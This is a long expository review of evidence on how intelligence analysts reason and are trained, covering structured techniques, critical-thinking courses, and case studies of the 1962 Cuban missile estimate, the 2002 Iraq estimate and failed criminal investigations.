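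Van Gelder, Kruger and colleagues (2020) studied professional analysts in *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques*. Van Gelder helped to build an online platform on which groups reason together and draft a report, using a new technique called Contending Analyses. The study compared reports that groups of analysts wrote on the platform with reports that the analysts produced using their organisations' usual methods and tools. The platform reports were much better reasoned, with an effect size of 1.37.

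Effects that large are rare in this field. If the scores follow a normal curve, the average report from the platform was better than about 91 per cent of the ordinary ones. A randomly chosen report from the platform would be better than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 83 per cent of the time.

The cause of the improvement is less clear, because analysts on the platform had colleagues, a new technique and new software all at once. Colleagues alone might account for much of it, since several people are likely to notice more gaps in an argument than one. If so, an agency might get most of the benefit without the platform by having three analysts comment on one another's drafts. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give some groups the platform without the technique, and others the technique without the platform.

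Even trained judges often disagree when scoring how well a report is reasoned, although the average of three or more judges is fairly reliable. Random disagreement would make a real effect look smaller, so it cannot explain such a large effect, but a preference shared by the judges could. If the platform encourages analysts to set out their reasons and answer objections, and the judges give marks for doing so, the reports will score well whether or not their conclusions are true.

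### How far the measures explain the disagreement

The trial with the four tribes shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Analysts who used ACH were more likely to list all the evidence, consider which facts were diagnostic and question their assumptions, so ACH might well have won if judges had scored the papers for signs of good reasoning. But the groups did not differ in accuracy, and ACH would have done poorly on coherence, because more than a third of the analysts who used it reached a conclusion that did not match their own table.

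Supervisors usually have to judge reports in the first of these ways, because they don't know the answer either. The professionals in the study by Zelik and colleagues cared a lot about how many hypotheses an analyst had considered. An ACH table displays that number, so it could make a supervisor more confident in a report without justifying that confidence. A well-argued report from a shared platform could do the same.

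Coherence has the opposite weakness. If someone's probabilities add up to 177 per cent, at least one must be wrong, but they can also be wrong when they add up to 100. An analyst who is 95 per cent sure that a brigade is on exercise, and divides the rest between an attack and flood relief, is coherent even if the brigade is crossing the border. Incoherent answers can also be easy to repair, as the arithmetic with the tribes showed, so a low coherence score is a reason to correct the numbers before considering whether to abandon the technique.

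Differences in what the experiments measured do not fully explain their conflicting results. Stromer-Galley and colleagues scored the quality of reasoning, which ought to favour a structured technique, yet the technique with fixed steps scored lower than the flexible one. Whitesmith, and separately Maegherman and colleagues, tested directly for confirmation bias, which ACH is meant to reduce, and found no benefit. The experiments with favourable results also tested different techniques, and van Gelder and colleagues added teamwork. All of these results are consistent with the possibility that teamwork and flexible tools improve the argument in a report, while Heuer's count of contrary evidence improves nothing.

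The next experiment could score the same reports for both quality of argument and accuracy. If analysts on a shared platform wrote better arguments and were also right more often, the case for the platform would be strong. If only the arguments improved, an agency might still want the platform, because clients can question a clear argument more easily than a vague one, but it should not tell them that the conclusions are more reliable.

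Researchers have studied abduction the least. In the trials with the tribes, the graffiti suspects and the two lettered hypotheses, they gave participants every possible answer, so the right one was always on the list. An analyst working on the brigade can't be sure of that. A fairer test of Heuer's first step would leave the flooded barracks off the list and count how many people thought of them, with and without the technique. None of the experiments described here included a language model, so researchers could also run this test on analysts who ask one for explanations they have missed.

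## How critical thinking is taught to analysts

Most of the experiments on structured techniques tested one procedure at a time. Intelligence agencies also teach critical thinking as a general habit, in the hope that analysts will examine their own reasoning whatever procedure they use. In the United States, the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 called for better education for analysts. In *Critical Thinking and Intelligence Analysis*, Moore (2007) points out that the act did not define that education. David Moore taught analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and wrote the book partly to fill this gap.

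### Moore's case for teaching it

Moore argues that universities send the agencies graduates who have never learned to think critically. In a Californian study from the 1990s, 89 per cent of the university teachers interviewed said critical thinking was the main aim of their teaching. Only 19 per cent could define it, and only 9 per cent evidently used it in class every day. Slightly fewer than half of the NSA recruits Moore talked to had encountered the subject at college, mostly in a single class. When he asked recruits what critical thinking involved, they typically answered "thinking outside the box".

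Moore's conversations are weaker evidence of a shortage than they seem, because they were informal and tested whether people could define critical thinking, not whether they could do it. A recruit who has never heard the term may still ask whether two reports came from the same source.

Moore argues that better thinking would prevent some intelligence failures. Analysts who question their assumptions should be harder to deceive, and those who record their reasoning allow colleagues to check it after a mistake. He expects some failures however well analysts think, so any benefit would have to appear as fewer failures over time. He concedes that even such a decline could be a coincidence.

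Two experts who wrote commentaries for the book had reservations. One of them, Gregory Treverton, a former vice-chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, worried that making analysts explain their methods might make the best of them worse, as chess masters play worse when they have to explain their moves. A similar argument draws on experiments in which people chose consumer goods better without conscious deliberation. Moore replies that those experiments measured preferences, while an intelligence question has a best answer. This doesn't fully answer Treverton, because chess moves can also be right or wrong. A better answer is that chess masters learn within hours whether their hunches were good, while analysts often never find out.

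The other commentator, Jeffrey Cooper, wanted agencies to check that the training worked before they spread it widely.

### What the courses contain

The NSA course that Moore developed lasts 40 hours, usually one four-hour session a week for ten weeks, with at most 21 students. The instructor teaches mainly by asking questions. Students read Heuer and other authors and summarise each chapter on a page. They learn 14 structured methods, try them on problems from their own jobs, and finish with a team project that applies at least five of them to a real intelligence issue.

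Moore warns against what he calls pseudo-critical thinking. His example is a textbook puzzle about two cyclists, in which the student works out the length of a race without examining their own reasoning. He also thinks people wrongly equate critical thinking with structured methods. His own course could encourage this mistake, because it covers 14 methods in 40 hours, which leaves less than three hours for each. Students could easily learn to fill in each method's table without learning to examine their reasoning.

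The Royal Australian Air Force gives its new analysts a shorter list. Vandepeer (2014), in *Applied Thinking for Intelligence Analysis*, a book written to support their introductory training, describes five formal methods that one person or a small team can use quickly, often with just a pen and paper:

- **Backcasting** means planning backwards from the finished report to the work needed to produce it.
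- **Mind mapping** means drawing the parts of a problem as branches from a central idea.
- **Nominal group technique** is a quieter form of brainstorming. Each person writes down ideas alone, and the group sees them only after someone has collected them all.
- **A pre-mortem** starts by assuming that the assessment has turned out to be wrong. The analysts then list plausible reasons why.
- **Indicators and warnings** are lists of observable signs that a situation is changing.

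Nominal group technique and the pre-mortem both help with abduction. If a senior analyst opens a meeting by saying that the brigade is preparing to attack, a colleague who follows the weather may never mention the flooded barracks. In nominal group technique, everyone writes down their ideas before anyone speaks, so that colleague is more likely to include the flood. A pre-mortem gives the group a second chance to find other explanations. If the group has concluded that the brigade left for an exercise, its members assume that this was wrong and have to think of another reason for the brigade to leave.

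Vandepeer also teaches students to look for the problem behind a question. A commander who asks about the threat to an aircraft may really be deciding whether to fly the mission. Another technique, known as Alexander's question, is to ask what new information would change your mind. An analyst who believes the brigade is on an exercise might answer "ammunition moving to the border". An analyst who can't think of an answer is probably no longer treating that explanation as a hypothesis.

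Noel Hendrickson, a philosopher at James Madison University whom Vandepeer quotes, defined critical thinking as a process of forming "well-justified true conclusions". The courses he developed for future analysts cover hypothesis testing, causal analysis, counterfactual reasoning and strategy assessment, each of which addresses a different kind of question. In the brigade case, the analyst might ask which explanation is true, what caused the departure, whether the brigade would have left without the flood, and what each side could do next. The question about the flood is useful to teach separately because a flood can come just before a departure without causing it.

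### Standards and skills applied to a draft

Courses for analysts draw mainly on two accounts of critical thinking. Richard Paul and Linda Elder, of the Foundation for Critical Thinking, describe the parts of any piece of reasoning and the standards it should meet. The philosopher Peter Facione describes six skills that a good thinker uses.

Under Paul and Elder's model, the analyst first breaks the draft into eight elements. Its purpose is to help a commander decide whether to reinforce the border, and the question is why the brigade left. The evidence is the record of past departures, and the inference is that this one is like them. The assumption behind that inference is that a flood makes no difference. The main concept is "routine". The point of view is that of someone who has watched many harmless departures, and the implication is that the commander can leave the border as it is. The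 analyst then checks the draft against nine standards.

| Standard | A question about the draft |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Does "routine" mean an exercise, or anything short of an attack? |
| Accuracy | Did this brigade really leave? |
| Precision | How likely is "probably"? |
| Relevance | Do departures in ordinary weeks bear on one after a flood? |
| Depth | Could the army be using its habit of night exercises as cover? |
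| Breadth | How would the departure look to someone who studies floods? |
| Logic | Does the record support the conclusion? |
| Significance | Does the draft deal with the most important evidence, such as the field hospital? |
| Fairness | Does it state the case for an attack as a believer would? |

A statement can meet some of these standards and fail others. As Moore points out, "the world is flat" is clear but false. Similarly, an analyst's description of a roadside bomb's location could be clear, accurate and precise but irrelevant to a commander who only wants to know how to move troops by air.

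Facione's model focuses more on what the analyst should do than on what to check for. *Applying a Critical Thinking Framework to Improve Intelligence Analysis* (Hess and Friedel, 2015) explains what each of the six skills requires of an intelligence analyst. The last column of the table applies the skills to the brigade.

| Skill | What the analyst does | With the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Works out what information means in its context | Asks what a night departure means in this army |
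| Analysis | Separates facts from opinions and assumptions, and sees how they connect | Separates the observed departure from the assumption that it resembles earlier ones |
| Evaluation | Judges the sources and the strength of the argument | Asks how the observer could tell which brigade it was |
| Inference | Forms hypotheses and draws conclusions | Adds flood relief and works out what it would predict |
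| Explanation | Presents the conclusion with the reasons for it | Tells the commander why an exercise is likelier than an attack |
| Self-regulation | Checks and corrects his or her own reasoning | Asks whether a dozen false alarms have made an attack hard to believe in |

The two accounts fit together quite well, because an analyst who evaluates an argument needs standards to judge it by. Moore prefers Paul and Elder's model. He compared it with three other writers' models and found that only Paul and Elder's included the aim of improving the reasoning process itself. But Facione's model was not in that comparison, and the self-regulation it includes has much the same aim.

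Neither account replaces the methods for weighing evidence. An analyst applying the standard of precision will ask what "probably" means, but someone still has to estimate how much more likely a field hospital is before an attack than on an exercise. An analyst could also apply all 15 checks without thinking of the flooded barracks, because "breadth" and "inference" are reminders to consider other explanations but don't supply any.

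Facione and his colleagues add that people need the disposition to think critically as well as the skills. They list traits such as truth-seeking, open-mindedness and inquisitiveness. These traits matter when analysts are short of time, because someone who knows how to check a source may still not do it.

### How the courses present the three inferences

Moore gives students a short, useful rule: deduction shows what is necessarily true, induction what is probably true, and abduction what is plausibly true. His fuller explanation is less reliable. He writes that induction leads to several equally likely outcomes and gives the analyst no way to choose among them, but if most of a brigade's past night departures were exercises, induction favours an exercise the next time it leaves at night.

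Moore's example of deduction also needs care, because its conclusions follow only if the rules behind them have no exceptions. If troops are at the border, communications have increased and the leaders are in bunkers, the analyst deduces that war is imminent. If the leaders are still appearing in public, the analyst deduces that it is an exercise. A government that knows these rules can mislead the analyst by keeping its leaders in public view until it attacks. Moore recognises this danger. He reports that India learned from an earlier American diplomatic protest which signs of a nuclear test the United States was watching for, and hid them before its 1998 test.

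Vandepeer explains deduction with the syllogism about Socrates being mortal, and tells students that it clarifies what they already know. He warns that nobody can deduce what people will do from what they did before. He describes induction as "going out on a limb", such as judging the next mission by the last one. Abduction means finding the most plausible explanation of the available facts, as a doctor does when there is no time for more tests. He adds intuition as a fourth heading, and trusts it under much the same conditions as Kahneman and Klein do.

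These warnings are sensible, but a student could finish Vandepeer's pages on reasoning without realizing that analysts can also use deduction to work out what to look for next. Vandepeer comes closer to this point with Alexander's question, which he presents separately as a problem-solving technique.

The two books also use the word "abduction" differently. Moore uses it both for thinking of new explanations and for choosing the most likely one, while Vandepeer's definition covers only the second. A student who learned only Vandepeer's definition might think abduction begins once the list of hypotheses is complete.

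Vandepeer's account of ACH shows how a technique can change from one textbook to the next. He tells students to favour the hypothesis with the most evidence for it, whereas Heuer told them to favour the one with the least evidence against it. If every item counts either for or against every hypothesis, as in the brigade table, the two rules give the same ranking. The rankings can differ when some items don't apply to some hypotheses, so graduates of different courses may draw different conclusions from the same table.

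### A guide to use at work

Analysts can keep using a checklist after a course ends. After their surveys found that many British analysts skipped or delayed planning, Dhami and Careless wrote the Analysis Support Guide for a British organisation that works with intercepted communications. The guide follows the six stages of their workflow, from understanding the client's needs to communicating the conclusion, and gives prompts, questions, and signs of good and poor practice for each stage.

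The planning prompts are close to Peirce's advice on testing a hypothesis. Before collecting any data, the analyst states a hypothesis, works out what information would support or disprove it, compares ways of getting that information and decides how to record it. The table gives one pair of signs from each stage.

| Stage | Good practice | Poor practice |
|---|---|---|
| Understand requirements | Questions the client to find the real need | Goes straight to the data |
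| Plan | Plans to challenge a hypothesis before trying to confirm it | Plans activities instead of outcomes |
| Obtain data | Looks in relevant places for specific things | Looks everywhere, or only in favourite tools |
| Process data | Seeks out anomalies | Ignores data that do not fit existing assumptions |
| Interpret data | Gives more weight to evidence that contradicts a hypothesis or separates it from others | Overlooks evidence against a hypothesis |
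| Communicate | Separates fact from analysis | Holds back conclusions until every ambiguity is resolved |

Analysts can use the signs to assess their own work or a colleague's. Experienced analysts may go through some stages by intuition if they then explain their thinking clearly enough for others to challenge it.

Some of this advice could do harm if analysts followed it too strictly. Looking only "in relevant places for specific things" saves time, but the analyst has to know in advance which places are relevant, as analyst 7 did in the Ariane study. An analyst who searches only for exercises, attacks and flood relief is less likely to find a report about a flooded barracks. The guide does tell analysts to look for anomalies, but at the next stage, after they have collected their data.

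The advice to give more weight to contradictory evidence has the same weakness as Heuer's count, because weak contradictory evidence may be less informative than strong supporting evidence.

Fourteen volunteers from one intelligence organisation reviewed the first version of the guide, rating each part from 1 to 11 and writing comments. All were analysts or had been before moving into management or training. The six-stage workflow averaged 8.6 for how well it represented the way analysts in their organisation should work. The prompts for the six stages averaged between 8.2 and 9.5, and the signs of good practice between 8.5 and 10.1.

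The guide changed more in response to reviewers' comments than to their ratings. Reviewers thought a flowchart for finding one's place in the workflow was too simple and might be patronising, so Dhami and Careless removed it. They also replaced a long form, which many reviewers found off-putting, with a single page of questions. The reviewers wanted more emphasis on deadlines and resources in planning, and on challenging the client where necessary.

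Experienced people reviewed the guide's content and recognised its advice as good practice, and their review probably made the guide easier to use. But they didn't use the guide on a problem, so their ratings can't show whether it improves anyone's conclusions. Experienced analysts could agree with advice that doesn't work, just as agencies agreed for years that ACH reduced bias.

### Do the courses improve analysis?

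Hess and Friedel built a framework for intelligence analysts by combining Facione's six critical thinking skills with the US Army's standard process for studying a battlefield, in which analysts define the environment, describe its effects on operations, evaluate the threat and work out what the enemy may do. Analysts using the framework sort information into a grid, with political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information factors on one side and areas, structures, capabilities, organisations, people and events on the other. Hess and Friedel report that the framework improved intelligence analysis, particularly by novices, but their study doesn't establish this.

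Twenty-six cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point learned the framework and applied it to an invented insurgency. The study used the work of five of them, chosen at random, who said in interviews that the framework was organised and fairly easy to use. Five colonels, all former brigade commanders, then examined the cadets' work and compared it to that of experienced analysts. Some preferred it to anything they had seen before.

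The colonels' praise is a good sign, because commanders have to use such work. But nobody measured how well the cadets reasoned before the training, and no other cadets did the same exercise without the framework. West Point cadets might have impressed the colonels anyway. Nobody checked the cadets' conclusions against a known answer either, so the claim of improvement rests on the opinions of ten people.

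The cadets and the colonels agreed that the grid was the most valuable part. Its headings are lists of military factors, and none is one of Facione's skills. The grid may well have helped the cadets notice more, but they might have done just as well with the grid alone. Hess and Friedel also compared the results with two successful campaigns against insurgents, in the Philippines and Malaya. These campaigns show why an army should study a population's needs, but the commanders won them decades before anyone devised the framework.

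The study would have been much more informative if half of the 26 cadets had used the Army's ordinary process and the colonels had scored all the work without knowing which process each cadet had used.

Other evaluations are less closely related to intelligence work or give less detail. Moore cites a doctoral thesis by Jennifer Reed, who found that community college students thought more critically after one history course that taught a model of critical thinking. Part of her study examined how students interpreted historical documents, which is fairly close to an analyst's work. Hess and Friedel cite research by Schumm and colleagues at the US Army Command and General Staff College (2006), where students benefited from working together, answering probing questions and applying critical thinking to their own field. Both findings are encouraging, but neither shows that intelligence analysts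 reach more accurate conclusions after a course.

Most of the evidence on the larger courses for analysts is feedback from students. About 250 people had taken the NSA course by 2007, and they said that weekly sessions suited them best because they could practise in between. Moore admits that few measures show whether such courses and their textbooks work, so their value "remains undetermined". He takes the textbooks' repeated new editions as a sign that they are popular, though not necessarily effective.

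By 2021, more than 200 British analysts had taken a five-day introductory course built around Dhami and Careless's workflow. Instructors regularly assessed how well they applied it, and early feedback was positive. These assessments can show that students learned the six stages, but not that using them leads to better answers. Dhami and Careless acknowledge that they assume a good process can lead to a good outcome. They were preparing a randomised trial to test the guide.

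### Taking the training back to work

A course that improves analysts' reasoning in class may not change what they do at work. Psychologists call this the problem of transfer. Moore saw signs of it in the NSA recruits, who had usually learned critical thinking for one college subject and apparently received no encouragement to use it in others. He also thought people who finished his own ten-week course were still novices and could slip back into old habits.

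Hess and Friedel tried to make critical thinking easier to apply by building it into the job. They describe Paul and Elder's approach as training a general ability, and Facione's as applying skills within a particular field. An analyst who learns to evaluate sources while studying an insurgency doesn't have to work out later how to apply that skill to insurgencies.

Training designed for one kind of problem may not carry over to another. Hess and Friedel designed their framework for insurgency and terrorism, and they warn that it may be less useful in a conventional war or on a peacekeeping mission. An analyst who moved from an insurgency to the brigade might have to learn a new framework. A course can combine general and specialized training, as the NSA's does by teaching general standards and then having students apply them to problems from their own offices.

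Support and incentives after the course probably matter as much as the course itself. Analysts often told Moore that they had no time for such methods. He wanted managers to take shorter versions of the course so that they would support analysts who used its methods. He also suggested paying analysts for critical thinking skills, as the NSA pays its linguists for languages, but deciding who has earned a bonus is difficult. The Defense Intelligence Agency once gave some of its staff a standard test, the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, but Moore doubted that it measured whether people could notice and correct their own mistakes. Tying bonuses to the test would also give analysts a reason to practise for it.

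The surveys of British analysts found little difference between those with and without training in analytic thinking, which is a further reason for doubt. But the surveys didn't measure what analysts could do when their course ended, so they can't show whether the training failed to transfer.

A randomised trial could test whether training improves analysts' work. An agency with 200 new analysts could train 100 of them at once, chosen at random, and the rest a year later. With groups of that size, it would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of 0.4 standard deviations, which is between small and medium. With groups of 25, as in the trial with the four tribes, the improvement would have to be about twice as large for the same chance of detection. Both groups would solve one problem just after the first group's course and another several months later, in their own offices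 and under their usual deadlines. If the trained analysts did better only on the first problem, the agency would know that they had learned from the course but had not carried what they learned into their later work.

Training analysts without finding out whether the training works could waste a lot of time. A 40-hour course for 10,000 analysts would take 400,000 hours, or more than 200 years of one person's full-time work, not counting homework or the instructors' time.

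## What reviews of real assessments show

Researchers can also study assessments that analysts wrote for real clients and deadlines, sometimes while an opponent was trying to fool them. If a government releases the documents, researchers can compare what the analysts concluded with what they knew at the time.

### The Cuban estimate of September 1962

In the summer of 1962, Soviet ships began bringing arms and personnel to Cuba on an unprecedented scale. On 29 August an American U-2 spy plane photographed sites for the SA-2, an anti-aircraft missile that could shoot down a U-2. American officials wanted to know whether the Soviet Union would also bring in nuclear-armed ballistic missiles that could reach the United States.

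In CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), a joint estimate approved on 19 September, the US intelligence agencies judged that the build-up was mainly meant to protect Fidel Castro's government from the United States. They thought that ballistic missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but that stationing them there would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and far riskier than anything it had yet done. The first missile equipment had probably landed more than a week before the agencies approved the estimate.

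The estimate combined an induction and a deduction. The induction was that the Soviet Union had never stationed such missiles abroad, even in Eastern Europe, so it probably would not station them in Cuba. The deduction was that Soviet leaders would avoid anything they expected to provoke a dangerous American reaction, and they would expect missiles in Cuba to provoke one, so they would not send any. Heitchue (2022) explains that the estimators thought Soviet leaders would foresee American outrage.

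The deduction was valid, but Soviet leaders did not judge the risk as the Americans expected. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Moore quotes, observes that American officials correctly predicted how their own government would react but wrongly assumed that the Soviets could predict it too.

Lehman (1962) saw a different fault in the induction. His *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* reviewed the agency's performance for its director a month after the crisis began. He agreed that the missiles had no precedent, but thought the estimators had relied on an outdated pattern. They were thinking of the slow Soviet aid programmes in Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia, although deliveries to Cuba were already much faster and Soviet personnel were very probably manning the new sites.

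The Indonesian programme had also changed. In August 1962, during Indonesia's dispute with the Netherlands over West New Guinea, six submarines with Soviet crews went on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command. The Soviet Union had just risked a clash with an American ally over an interest that was not vital to it, though Lehman conceded that the risk was far smaller than in Cuba. The estimators had a long record to generalise from, but the most recent cases differed from the earlier ones.

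The analysts considered the correct explanation but gave it too little weight. According to Lehman's extracts, they noted that missiles in Cuba could make up for a shortage of long-range missiles in the Soviet Union, and that the possibility needed careful examination.

### How others reached the right hypothesis

John McCone, the CIA's director, had been raising the possibility of ballistic missiles since August. The CIA's *Prelude to Crisis*, a collection of declassified documents, includes the cables he sent while on holiday on the Riviera. On 10 September he wrote that he found it difficult to explain such extensive and costly defences, which seemed to exceed those of most Soviet satellites. He suggested they might be there to hide the installation of ballistic missiles. His reasoning closely follows Peirce's form of abduction.

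The estimators replied that other explanations for the SA-2s were more reasonable. On 20 September McCone added that a missile base would give the Soviet Union a strong bargaining position in other disputes, so it might take an unexpected risk to get one.

The scholars James Blight and David Welch, whom Moore cites, object that McCone's inference was weak because the Soviet Union had also sent SA-2s to Egypt, Syria and Indonesia without sending nuclear missiles. They are right that the SA-2s alone did little to show whether ballistic missiles were coming. To use invented numbers, suppose that an analyst gave ballistic missiles a prior probability of 2 per cent, and that SA-2s were 95 per cent likely if ballistic missiles were coming and 60 per cent likely if they were not. Seeing SA-2s would then raise the probability of ballistic missiles to only about 3 per cent.

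But the scale of the defences also puzzled McCone. If that scale, the speed of the deliveries and the presence of Soviet crews were together five times as likely with ballistic missiles on the way as without them, the probability that missiles were coming would rise to about 14 per cent. That would justify sending a plane to look, though an analyst could still reasonably call the missiles unlikely.

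McCone wrongly expected the missiles to arrive after the defences were complete. The first equipment had probably landed two or three days before his cable of 10 September. Lehman found that senior officials also expected ballistic missiles to come later, which may have made new photographs seem less urgent.

CIA analysts reached the same hypothesis from refugee reports. They had good reason for doubt, because the agency's files held 211 reports of missile activity in Cuba from before 1962, all false or mistaken. These showed that false reports were common, but analysts could not learn from them how to recognise a true one, because there were no such missiles in Cuba when the reports were made.

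The analysts needed details that would distinguish a ballistic missile from an anti-aircraft one. One witness saw a convoy of trailers in Havana, estimated their length at 65 to 70 feet, and later picked out the Soviet SS-4 ballistic missile from photographs. Another saw a convoy heading towards San Cristóbal in western Cuba. The analysts noticed that the two accounts fitted together and asked for photographs of the area. The table, which mainly follows Lehman's reconstruction, shows how far the news lagged behind events.

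| Date in 1962 | In Cuba | In Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 September | A ship probably lands the first large ballistic missile equipment | |
| 10 September | | McCone's cable arrives; officials plan flights that avoid known SA-2 sites |
| 12 September | A witness sees the trailers in Havana | |
| 17 September | The first convoys probably reach San Cristóbal; a second witness sees a convoy | |
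| 19 September | | The agencies approve their estimate |
| 21 September | | The CIA circulates the first witness's report |
| 27 September | | The second witness's report arrives |
| 1–3 October | | Analysts request photographs of San Cristóbal |
| 14 October | A U-2 photographs the missile site | |
| 16 October | | President Kennedy sees the evidence |

### Would critical thinking have changed the result?

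Moore argues that analysts had seen so many absurd reports from Cuba that they concluded all such reports were false, and then deduced that each new one must be false too. He sees no sign that they used abduction. He thinks questions from Paul and Elder's model, such as what the expensive SA-2s were protecting, could have exposed the deception earlier. He also thinks discovery in August would have given Kennedy more diplomatic options.

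Lehman's review contradicts much of this. The analysts were suspicious of the reports, but they kept checking them. Between mid-August and mid-October, one CIA office sent photo interpreters 13 memoranda about 25 reports that might point to offensive weapons. McCone and the estimators also both used abduction. He explained the SA-2s as cover for ballistic missiles, and they explained them as protection for Castro. Moore calls it a mystery why analysts believed the two refugees after dismissing so many others, but Lehman gives a plausible reason, which is that the first report was unusually detailed and the second matched it.

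Nobody could have photographed ballistic missiles in Cuba in August, because none had arrived. According to Lehman, a photograph could have shown the equipment at San Cristóbal no earlier than 17 September.

Better questions might still have led to an earlier discovery. On 29 September a U-2 photographed the Isle of Pines, just south of western Cuba. If it had also flown over San Cristóbal in clear weather, it could have found the missiles 15 days earlier. McCone had urged frequent repeat flights on 7 September, but at a White House meeting three days later, officials saw no immediate need to photograph western Cuba again. Someone could have challenged that decision by asking what might have changed there since August.

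However, the officials also had reasons that had little to do with the analysts' thinking. A U-2 had just flown over Soviet territory, and the United States had lost another over China. Secretary of State Dean Rusk insisted on safer routes. The estimate came nine days after this meeting, so it cannot have caused the decision, and Lehman found no evidence that anyone cited it against later flights. Bad weather then delayed the programme on 20 of its 26 days. Moore's case that critical thinking would have improved the estimate is therefore stronger than the case that it would have changed the course of the crisis.

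Secrecy also kept analysts from testing their hypothesis. Few of those working on Cuba knew that the September flights would avoid the west of the island, so they were waiting for photographs that nobody had arranged to take. An analyst who did not know the flight plan could easily have taken the lack of photographs as evidence that the missiles were not there, when it was not evidence either way.

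The CIA had also banned its current intelligence publications from reporting missile sites until photo interpreters had checked them, and a broader ban followed. According to a paper with McCone's comments, now in the National Security Archive, a publishing ban had prolonged the scepticism. Lehman estimated that without the restrictions, Kennedy might have heard of suspicious activity at San Cristóbal at most slightly more than a week sooner.

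Sherman Kent headed the board that drafted the estimate. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), an article for the CIA's journal, he recalled that his staff had worked faster than usual. The introduction to the CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* judges the estimate much more harshly, counting it among the greatest blunders of its kind in American intelligence.

Years before the Cuban missile crisis, Kent had written that analysts should have more training than other people in guarding against their "intellectual frailties". *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007) concludes from the Cuban case that awareness of mental traps is not enough. This is a good reason to look for methods that do more than warn analysts about bias, but it doesn't show which methods would have worked in 1962.

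### The Iraqi estimate of 2002

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion of 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A presidential commission later concluded, in a passage that Moore quotes, that the agencies had been "wedded to a set of assumptions about Iraq" and had concentrated on reports that seemed to confirm them.

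The central assumption was that Iraq still had the weapons. Moore thinks analysts should have asked what they would expect to see if Saddam Hussein had got rid of them. As with a hidden nuclear test, finding nothing would not have shown whether he had done so.

Even so, repeated failures to find weapons should gradually lower an analyst's confidence. As an invented example, suppose an analyst is initially 90 per cent sure that the weapons exist, and a search would miss them 70 per cent of the time. After one search that finds nothing, the probability falls to about 86 per cent. It falls to 60 per cent after five independent searches and 20 per cent after ten. An analyst who takes each failure as further evidence that Iraq is hiding the weapons well will stay at 90 per cent or go higher.

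The agencies did argue about one alternative explanation. The CIA thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, while specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely to be for ordinary rockets. Moore believes this debate came close to correcting the estimate but failed because the two sides argued about their conclusions and not about how they had reached them. They could usefully have asked which features of the tubes a rocket maker would want and a centrifuge builder would not, since features that suited both uses could not separate the two hypotheses.

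Moore finds the same habit of mind in the failure to foresee Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. He argues that Soviet instructors had trained Iraq's army, so analysts who studied Soviet doctrine "would then have known" that troops massed on a border were going to cross it. That claim is far too strong, because governments also mass troops to threaten a neighbour or win concessions, and an analyst who followed this rule would raise many false alarms. The doctrine looks decisive now because we know the troops crossed.

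### Structured techniques in published assessments

The intelligence failure over Iraq encouraged American agencies to promote structured techniques more strongly. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), Artner, Girven and Bruce of RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed three small samples to examine how often such techniques appeared in finished work and what they seemed to add.

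| Sample | Documents | Documents with a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA intelligence assessments posted in two weeks of July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council products posted in July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers from 2013 on four issues | 20 | 8 |

In total, 18 of the 63 documents (29 per cent) used a technique. The true share across all intelligence products may well be lower, because the researchers chose mostly longer papers, where they expected to find more techniques. But they may also have missed techniques that analysts used early in a project and did not mention in the final text. They thought this unlikely for most of the CIA assessments, because almost all of those included a note on how the analysts had designed the project.

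Ten of the 18 documents used alternative scenarios, which describe several ways a situation could develop. Others used indicators, a check of key assumptions or an exercise in which two teams argued for different conclusions. Artner and colleagues describe no use of analysis of competing hypotheses, although experimenters have tested that technique most.

The documents that used structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes. Most of the others assumed that current trends would continue, and one National Intelligence Council memo relied on a crucial assumption that the researchers thought questionable. One assessment with an assumptions check listed four premises behind a widely shared judgement, weighed the evidence for each and considered what would follow if it were false. The 1962 estimators could have done the same with their belief that Soviet leaders would foresee the American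 reaction.

Part of this advantage exists by definition, because a paper built around several scenarios has to discuss several outcomes. Analysts also chose when to use the techniques, and may have picked them for questions that already invited more than one answer, since every document that used one dealt mainly with future possibilities. Most of the scenario papers did not explain how the analysts had arrived at their scenarios, and some listed signs to watch for that were too general to observe.

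Artner and colleagues did not check whether any of the assessments proved accurate. They called their work a pilot study and did not generalise from it to other intelligence products. The Cuban estimate is a reason for caution about their main finding, because the analysts who wrote it considered a submarine base, light bombers and ballistic missiles but still got the most important judgement wrong.

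### Fifty failed criminal investigations

Police cases are useful to researchers because later evidence sometimes proves that a suspect was innocent. Tuominen describes a review by Rossmo and Pollock (2019) of 50 failed criminal investigations: 43 wrongful convictions, three wrongful arrests, two unsolved crimes, one failure to arrest and one crime that police ignored. Rossmo and Pollock found confirmation bias in 74 per cent of all cases and 80 per cent of the wrongful convictions. They also found tunnel vision, groupthink and a rush to judgement, and stressed that these problems can cause or worsen one another.

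Confirmation bias was common in these failures, but the figures do not show how much it raises the risk of failure, because the review included no successful investigations for comparison. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 investigations fail, and that 37 of those 50, the same 74 per cent, involve confirmation bias. The table shows that how much the bias raises the risk depends on how common it is in the other 950.

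| Share of successful investigations with the bias | Failure rate with the bias | Failure rate without the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 28 per cent | 1.5 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 5.3 per cent | 4.4 per cent |

In the first row, confirmation bias is associated with a far higher risk of failure. In the second, it makes little difference. A reviewer who looked only at the failures would see the same 74 per cent in both cases. The experiments on bias make it reasonable to suspect a real effect, but this review can't measure its size.

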